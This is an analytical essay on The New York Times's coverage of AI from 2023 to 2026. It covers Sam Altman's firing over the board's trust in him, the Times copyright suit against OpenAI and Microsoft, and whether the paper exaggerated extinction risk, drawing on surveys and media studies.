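Willison wrote on his blog on November 20 that The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported the theory that the firing came from disagreements over commercialization and safety. But two days later he called the Times story the first reporting he had seen that offered "a glimmer of an explanation".

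The December reconstruction added the most serious accusation. People with knowledge of the conversations said Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed. McCauley told the directors this was "absolutely false", while an OpenAI spokeswoman said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. The board also worried that Altman was not telling it all his plans for a chip project with investors in the Middle East. Mickle and colleagues introduced the firing as a clash between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige, but most of the incidents they reported were about whether the directors could believe Altman.

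### Safety against commerce

Two Times columnists saw a larger meaning in the crisis. In *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now* (November 2023), Kevin Roose described two visions of AI, one as a profitable tool like the steam engine and the other as something closer to an alien life form that people must restrain. With Altman's return, he wrote, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." He expected any cautious members of the new board to lack the old board's power to shut the company down.

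Klein's *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess* (November 2023) was more careful about why Altman was fired. The best explanation Klein had heard was that the board fired him for exactly the reason it gave, which was that he was making it hard for the directors to control the commercial company. The problem was partly communication and partly the pace of deals and products. Klein did not know whether the board had been right. He focused on what happened when it tried to use its power and Microsoft offered to rebuild the company elsewhere. He wrote that the board was supposed to be an off switch, but "there is no off switch." He thought regulation was a job for governments, but doubted that they could stop a dangerous system either, because AI companies might leave any country that cracked down.

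By early December Klein had become more certain that AI safety had not caused the dispute. New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023) quotes him telling Roose and Newton on his podcast that this was "clearly" so. He had resisted the conclusion until people on both sides convinced him. Roose did not dispute it and argued that structures like OpenAI's were giving way to the demands of shareholders.

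Roose's claim about who won has held up better than his claim about why they fought. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, a decision that Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) said left billionaires in control. By spring 2025 OpenAI had raised another $40 billion and was considering becoming fully for-profit. Roose's column left out the commercial side of the employees' letter. A pending investment that valued OpenAI at $86 billion would have let many of them sell shares, and the investor had indicated it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

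### What later evidence adds

In 2025, the reporter Keach Hagey published a detailed account of the firing in a book excerpt, which DeepLearning.AI, an education company, summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The test makes it a little more plausible that Deepa Gupta, who complained from India in November 2022 about a rude chatbot called Sydney, was using an early version of the system Roose talked to. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

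Hagey also reported that Murati had raised doubts about Altman with directors, and that she, Toner and Sutskever had begun documenting his conduct. The December reconstruction showed Murati only as an executive who had no answers when Nadella called her. Leaving out her earlier role made the firing look more like a decision by outsiders than it was.

Sutskever's memos to the independent directors are further evidence of this. He sent them in the fall of 2023 as disappearing messages, with about 70 pages of Slack conversations and personnel documents, some of which came from Murati. He accused Altman of misleading executives and the board, including about internal safety procedures, and put lying first in a list of Altman's alleged habits. Sutskever later testified in a deposition that he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, so his public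 regret did not show that he had come to trust Altman.

The main issue was therefore Altman's honesty, including his honesty about safety. The directors thought he had misled them about safety reviews, among other things, and their job was to oversee a technology they considered dangerous. The evidence doesn't suggest that they had discovered a frightening new model and had to stop it. Metz's first story was right about Sutskever's fears but made them too central, while the staff message wrongly excluded safety altogether.

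People still dispute whether Altman meant to deceive anyone. He has attributed the criticism to a tendency to avoid conflict. Sutskever's lawyer denied the report that Sutskever had threatened to quit over a colleague's promotion. It is also unclear how much the directors were protecting themselves. If Altman had removed Toner, he would probably have had the votes to choose new directors, which gave his opponents a reason to act quickly whatever they thought about safety.

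### "Ego, Fear and Money"

On December 3 the Times began a series on how the industry had reached this point. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the first article, drew on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, including two people who had been at Elon Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. The article opens at that party, where Musk argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page imagined people merging with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence competing, with the best winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life, and their friendship ended soon afterward.

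The article argues that those who profess the greatest fear of AI "are among the most determined to create it". Demis Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, believing that they understood the risks and could protect the world from them. Musk invested in it after Hassabis remarked that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars. When Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, the founders insisted on an independent ethics board and a ban on military uses. The sale ended Musk's influence over DeepMind, and he then helped found OpenAI, which he left after failing to take it over. Dario Amodei and other researchers later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In *A.I.'s big year*, a newsletter about the series, Weise and Metz concluded that each split created another competitor and made all of them move faster.

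The pattern fits Musk, Hassabis and Amodei well. It fits Page badly, since he wasn't afraid, and Microsoft appears in the story mostly as an investor looking for a return. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, said there was no contradiction because the aim was to reduce the dangers of a technology with huge benefits. The article reported his answer without examining it. Whether he was right depends on whether the safety-minded labs made AI safer than it would otherwise have been, which can't be determined from interviews about quarrels and acquisitions. The reporters also wrote that Amodei's group had tried to get OpenAI's board to push Altman out, although Anthropic had said in the November 21 story that there was "no attempt to 'oust'" him.

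A companion list by J. Edward Moreno, *Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement* (December 2023), drew more criticism than the article. It named twelve people, all men. VentureBeat's *Fei-Fei Li and the binders full of women in AI* criticized the list for omitting Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud whose memoir had just come out. The founder of a podcast about women in technology started a petition, *We Demand The New York Times to Update the AI Influencers List*. The following year, Brookings' *Recognizing the unhidden figures in AI* also cited the omission.

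The objection is sound and also applies to the article. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's reprint names only two women, Musk's wife at the time and an OpenAI researcher who graded GPT-4's answers to a biology test. A history of founders and billionaires will feature mostly men, but judging by its title, the list was meant to cover the people behind a whole movement.

### The copyright lawsuit

On December 27, after nine months of failed negotiations, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in New York, according to Tobitt's *Why New York Times lawsuit seeks destruction of OpenAI and Microsoft LLMs* (2024). The Times alleged that the companies had copied millions of its articles to train their models and that the resulting products competed with it. IPWatchdog's *New York Times Takes on OpenAI, Microsoft* (2024) reported that the Times also alleged that ChatGPT and Bing Chat, the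 product behind Sydney, reproduced its text word for word and attributed false statements to the paper. The Times sought billions of dollars in damages and the destruction of models trained on its work.

The suit alleges a present, commercial harm. In its complaint, the Times says that the companies "seek to free-ride" on its investment in journalism, as quoted in DW's *ChatGPT*, and warns that the public will suffer if newspapers can't pay for reporting. These claims don't involve future machines escaping control. They even rest partly on AI working well, because a chatbot that nobody trusted for news would take few readers away from the paper.

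The companies' main defense is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative," meaning it does something new with the material), the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims proceed in March 2025 and explained his reasons on April 4. The companies had not asked him to dismiss the central claim about training, as Axios' *NYT case against OpenAI and Microsoft can advance* pointed out, and he did not rule on fair use. He dismissed several claims about the removal of copyright notices. In August 2026, the plaintiffs dropped one theory of indirect liability after a Supreme Court decision, and Stein refused to let the Times add new ones against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein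 denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) describes the filings. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 0.00012%. The plaintiffs' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI also argued that the Times's revenue had grown and that two-thirds of its articles at issue appeared before 1981.

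These numbers are evidence against the charge that ChatGPT gives users Times articles. They are much less relevant to the charges that the Times and its fellow plaintiffs concentrated on, which were that OpenAI copied the articles to train ChatGPT and that a paraphrased answer can replace a visit to the paper's site. The plaintiffs said that OpenAI had obtained a research collection of 1.8 million Times articles under a license that allowed only noncommercial use. They also cited Microsoft's internal records of lower click-through rates to news sites from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. The figures are redacted in the public version of the filing.

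Two California judges ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use. OpenAI relies on both decisions, but both have limits. In the case against Anthropic, the judge accepted training but not other uses of pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. In the case against Meta, the judge called the evidence before him thin and suggested, in a passage the Times now quotes, that news might be especially vulnerable to competition from AI-generated text.

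The Trump administration has taken OpenAI's side. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated September 1, the Department of Justice argued that training is highly transformative and that a ruling against training would threaten national security. It also said that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licenses, and that the fees would amount to "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". A Times spokesman replied that the administration was siding with "trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). In October, the Wikimedia Foundation proposed a middle position in which training was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Stein had not ruled by November 2, according to Rijo's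 *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If he leaves important questions open, a trial could follow in 2027.

### The paper's interest and its disclosures

The suit gives the Times a direct financial interest in how the public and the courts see OpenAI. A win could bring damages and would give it more bargaining power when selling licenses. The Times has sued three AI companies and licenses its work to a fourth, by PPC Land's count. Stories about careless or dishonest AI companies might help its case with the public, but the suit gives it little reason to promote fears of extinction.

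The Times published almost all of its 2023 coverage before it sued, but much of it while it was negotiating with OpenAI and Microsoft. If the talks lasted nine months, they were under way by about the time of the pause letter. Neither the November 21 story nor the December 9 reconstruction mentioned them. There is no evidence that the talks influenced the reporters, but readers of long investigations into OpenAI would have benefited from knowing about them.

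Since then, Times articles about OpenAI have carried a short note in parentheses. An August 2024 version said that the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and by November 2025 the note also said that the companies denied the claims. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI objects that the paper inserts its legal arguments into the middle of news stories. This complaint is weak because the notes are a sentence or two long, the later ones include OpenAI's denial, and readers need the information while reading about the company. OpenAI's other complaint, that the Times barely covered the two California rulings, would be more serious if true, because a disclosure can't make up for news that a paper leaves out.

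## Did the Times exaggerate the danger?

In 2023, critics accused the press, and sometimes the Times by name, of exaggerating AI's dangers or focusing on the wrong ones. The paper's Opinion pages contained the same disagreement. In February, Ezra Klein told readers to worry less about rogue chatbots than about the companies that own them. In March, he wrote that the people building AI believed they might be summoning demons.

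### Klein's two columns

Klein responded to the Sydney story in a February column that Portside reprinted as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* He found the conversation less eerie than other people had, because Roose had asked for something weird and the system had countless human stories about sinister AI to draw on. Klein was more worried about whom such systems would serve once the free demonstrations ended, a concern that doesn't require AI to have goals of its own. Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher, told him that language models were a bad fit for search engines because they learn "to make up things that look like facts". He argued that companies were putting them there anyway because search brings in advertising money. Because advertising is persuasion and language models are good at sounding like people, he feared a chatbot that knew his personal data and manipulated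 him for whichever advertiser paid most. He also warned that if governments waited too long, the winners would be rich enough to resist regulation.

In *This Changes Everything* (March 2023), Klein argued that AI was improving so fast that nobody could assume the world of 10 or 20 years later would resemble the present. He compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid lockdowns, when people who told their families to stock up on toilet paper sounded crazy. He wrote that nobody could explain these systems, since a printout of what happens between a question and its answer would run to billions of arithmetic operations. Many of the people building AI feared a catastrophe, but when Klein asked why they carried on, they often said they had a responsibility to bring this new intelligence into the world. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made any proposal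 to slow down seem childish. He concluded that people must either adapt much faster or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow AI down, and that even both might not be enough.

Klein considered whether the builders had lost perspective, as the keenest believers in cryptocurrency had. He didn't think so, because AI was already doing remarkable things, such as predicting the structures of proteins. That is a good reason to think AI matters, but it doesn't show that the builders were right about catastrophe, and Klein never described how one would happen. One of his concrete examples was that chatbots would already offer guidance on building biological weapons to anyone who asked cleverly enough, but later that year he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he did not think the models could provide real help with that.

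By then Klein had specific policies in mind. He did not expect a campaign to slow AI down to succeed, so he wanted Congress to demand better products, which would have the same effect. For example, if companies had to explain how their systems reach decisions, they would have to hold back, because they did not know how to explain it. He also thought developers should bear some liability for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. He said a microwave maker is responsible if the oven blows up, but not if someone uses it to hit another person. He had more doubts about outside audits. The auditors he had talked to had not convinced him that anyone understood the models well enough, and a passed audit might give false reassurance. His liability proposal would cover the dangers in both columns, including a foreseeable scam and a system that escapes control.

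### The survey behind the 10 percent

Klein's most alarming number came from a survey of AI researchers. He reported that the median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something comparably bad. For that survey, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021. It received only 738 replies, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17 percent.

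Fewer than half of those 738 people answered a direct question about extinction, which came in two versions. In the first, 149 people estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer among the 162 people who received it was 10%.

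Klein quoted the second version accurately but didn't mention the first, which produced a figure half as large. The 10% is also the stranger result, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts suggested that the gap came either from noise, since different people answered each version, or from the common tendency to find a more specific story more believable. Later in the column Klein quoted Katja Grace, "an A.I. safety researcher", but didn't say that she had helped run the survey.

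The historian Yuval Harari, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, stretched the survey further in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (March 2023). They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 percent. They wrote that more than 700 researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had taken the survey, and that half of them gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10 percent chance. But AI Impacts chose people because of their conference papers, regardless of where they worked. The claim about half matches the median of the 162 people who got the second version, so it describes roughly 80 people, or 2% of those AI Impacts contacted.

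Answers to a broader question partly support Harari and colleagues. AI Impacts asked how good or bad the long-run effect would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of those who answered, 48% put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. But 25% put the chance at zero, and the plane comparison leaves them out. The comparison also implies more knowledge than the respondents had, because engineers can test a plane they have built, while the respondents were judging machines that did not yet exist.

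The low response rate matters most if worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts explained in its *FAQ* on methods that it had kept the topic vague in its invitations, offered payment and sent many reminders. Its 2023 follow-up, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found a similar result in a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers. Among the 1,321 people who answered the first version of the question, the median was again 5%, while some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

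Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that even this survey may have been biased toward alarm. Some bias is possible, but a sample of worried people would probably have given very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% before the talks.

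A fair summary in March 2023 would have said that the typical respondent put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and that researchers disagreed enormously. Klein also asked whether readers would work on a technology with a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity, a question that is almost as uncomfortable at 5 percent. The Times gave the survey an unusually large audience. Five of the ten notable citations that AI Impacts lists are Times pieces, including a column by David Wallace-Wells called *A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us*.

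Other guest essays that year had little to do with extinction. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote about what chatbots cannot do. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote about the market power of large technology companies, and the critic Evgeny Morozov wrote about the ideology behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Regular readers of the Opinion pages therefore read several incompatible accounts of what was wrong with AI.

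### The outside critics

In Flux in November 2023, Beatrice Dias criticized the Times by name, complaining that Roose's report on the CAIS statement drew readers' attention to a hypothetical apocalypse and away from the oppression that AI already reinforces. She pointed to Joy Buolamwini, who showed that facial recognition often fails on dark-skinned faces, and to Timnit Gebru, who had predicted in her research several of the risks that executives were now warning about. She wrote that reports about extinction rarely mentioned either woman and relied on industry leaders, computer scientists and officials.

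Dias was right about whom reporters quoted, and Metz's story on Hinton had the same fault. It is harder to show that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks that claim into steps, in which extinction talk causes something, such as more hype and investment, and that effect then draws attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Biden's executive order, which came at the end of the most intense year of extinction talk, also included measures against discrimination.

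A second group of critics saw the warnings as advertising. In a March column that the Los Angeles Times (2023) later quoted in its news pages, Brian Merchant argued that for someone in Sam Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". An essay in Undark made the same charge and predicted that efforts to prevent extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs.

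The usual reply is that many of the people giving the warnings have believed them for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) made this point after Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. Many people saw his post as either a blunder or fear marketing, but Axios noted that Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, gives similar odds. Even a sincere warning can make a product look powerful, though, so a reporter should tell readers how the speaker might benefit, as Roose did in his feature on Anthropic.

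Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, thought journalists had contributed to a panic about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she listed the Sydney story among frightening articles that drew huge audiences. Kevin Scott of Microsoft had called the story "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". Her main complaint was that reporters quoted predictions of doom without explaining that two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, had promoted and funded much of the work behind those predictions.

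The newsroom did better on this point than she suggests. Its stories on the pause letter, Anthropic and Altman's firing all mentioned effective altruism. Her complaint fits Klein's March column better, since he did not tell readers who had run the survey, or that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had encouraged it and planned to pay for it before FTX went bankrupt. But the source of a warning is weak evidence of whether it is correct, and the respondents were conference authors whom AI Impacts had selected at random.

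Some journalists worried about understating the danger. In June the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) interviewed John Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for its *Q&A* (2023). CJR's writers suggested that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, since experts were debating whether it was one. Mecklin was more cautious. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's downsides seriously, and he stressed that scientists disagreed about whether superintelligent machines would ever exist. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial against "fearmongering narratives", makes a stronger case for coverage, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By this standard even a 5% estimate justifies a front-page story, although it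 doesn't justify leaving out the people who disagree.

### What researchers have measured

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. Software labeled the situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of warnings among all labels tripled. Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after. Specific abuses such as fraud accounted for much of the change, but vague threats from AI also roughly doubled.

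The number of articles changed far more than their tone did, rising from 132 a month to 842. That is about six times as many, although the study's abstract gives the growth as tenfold. With both changes combined, articles that mentioned danger rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Most of that increase would have happened even if the tone had stayed the same. The Times isn't in this sample, because Ryazanov and colleagues left out sites that require a subscription.

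*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The Times published 366 of them. A language model sorted the effects into seven categories. In the American articles, the most common were social, economic and environmental harms (37% of articles), followed by malicious uses such as disinformation and cyberattacks (31%). Failures and dangers of AI systems themselves appeared in 20%. That category includes both machines pursuing their own goals and ordinary unreliability, so extinction must have had a smaller share.

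An outlet's politics also affected its coverage. Malicious use appeared in 43% of the articles from right-wing American outlets, some of which complained that the government might use AI to spread left-wing ideas. When writing about the dangers of AI systems themselves, right-wing outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Allaham and colleagues placed the Times in a large center-left group and analyzed the group as a whole.

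Neither study shows what share of the Times's 2023 articles were about extinction. The 366 articles cover nearly three years, and paywalls and missing pages kept many others out of the sample. Counting the Times's 2023 articles by type of danger would test the charge of exaggeration better than either study can.

The growing coverage after ChatGPT's release may have led more Americans to think of AI as an extinction risk. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more awareness of extinction risks, asked 350 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Before seeing any of the test material, 12.3% mentioned AI, compared with 6.9% in a similar test in December 2022. That is a rise of 78%, not the 178% the group reported. The group thought the coverage might explain the rise, but people had also been using ChatGPT themselves.

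Each participant then read or watched one item from CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time or Fox News. None of the items came from the Times. Afterward, about 30% to 52% of each group of 50 gave AI a more prominent place in their answers. These results probably overstate the lasting effect. The participants answered the same questions right before and after a story about AI, so they could easily guess what the researchers were interested in, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

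*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of Dias's complaint. It reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Each participant saw five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the Times to keep the tone the same across subjects. The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought AI was more likely to cause in any case.

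In the second experiment, however, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias or fraud, but they can't show how months of coverage affect readers, or how editors, lawmakers and donors react. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, draws the same distinction and treats the effects on funding and regulation as open questions. At least one major donor, the Ford Foundation, was not distracted. In August 2023 it gave Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million, more than twice its 2021 grant.

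The Times exaggerated some details, such as the survey in its Opinion pages and Sydney's declaration of love "out of nowhere". The evidence doesn't show that extinction dominated its coverage as a whole, or that the coverage made readers care less about present harms. Its more common fault was to report that important people were afraid without explaining why or giving their opponents much space.

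### "Doom trolling"

The Times was still publishing this argument in June 2026, when the Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport wrote a guest essay titled *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. He attacked AI companies for solemnly describing the harm their products might do while acting as if they could not prevent it. His main example was an Anthropic report, *When A.I. Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might come close to designing its own successors and that people might lose control of it. Anthropic favored slowing down if possible, but not while less cautious developers raced ahead.

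Newport saw only two explanations. If the companies believe what they say, they must stop at once and lobby for everyone else to stop. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to attract investors and engineers or to burden smaller rivals with regulation. He called both explanations "monstrous". He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might start bursting into flames and that nothing could be done, because automotive technology was too important to slow down.

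This is close to what Percy Liang told Roose in 2023, and Dario Amodei's reply then still applies. A company can believe in the danger and also believe that the world would be worse off if it stopped and its less careful rivals continued. Newport answered that another person's possible wrongdoing doesn't give anyone the right to do the same. That is a serious moral objection, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the consequences. The comparison with Ford also misses Amodei's point, because Ford could make its own trucks safe whatever its rivals did.

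Newport's proposal does not depend on which explanation is right. The government had begun to offer voluntary risk assessments of new models before release. He wanted it to make them mandatory and to call the bluff of any company that boasted about how destructive its products could be. Mandatory assessments would be even more useful if the companies were telling the truth.
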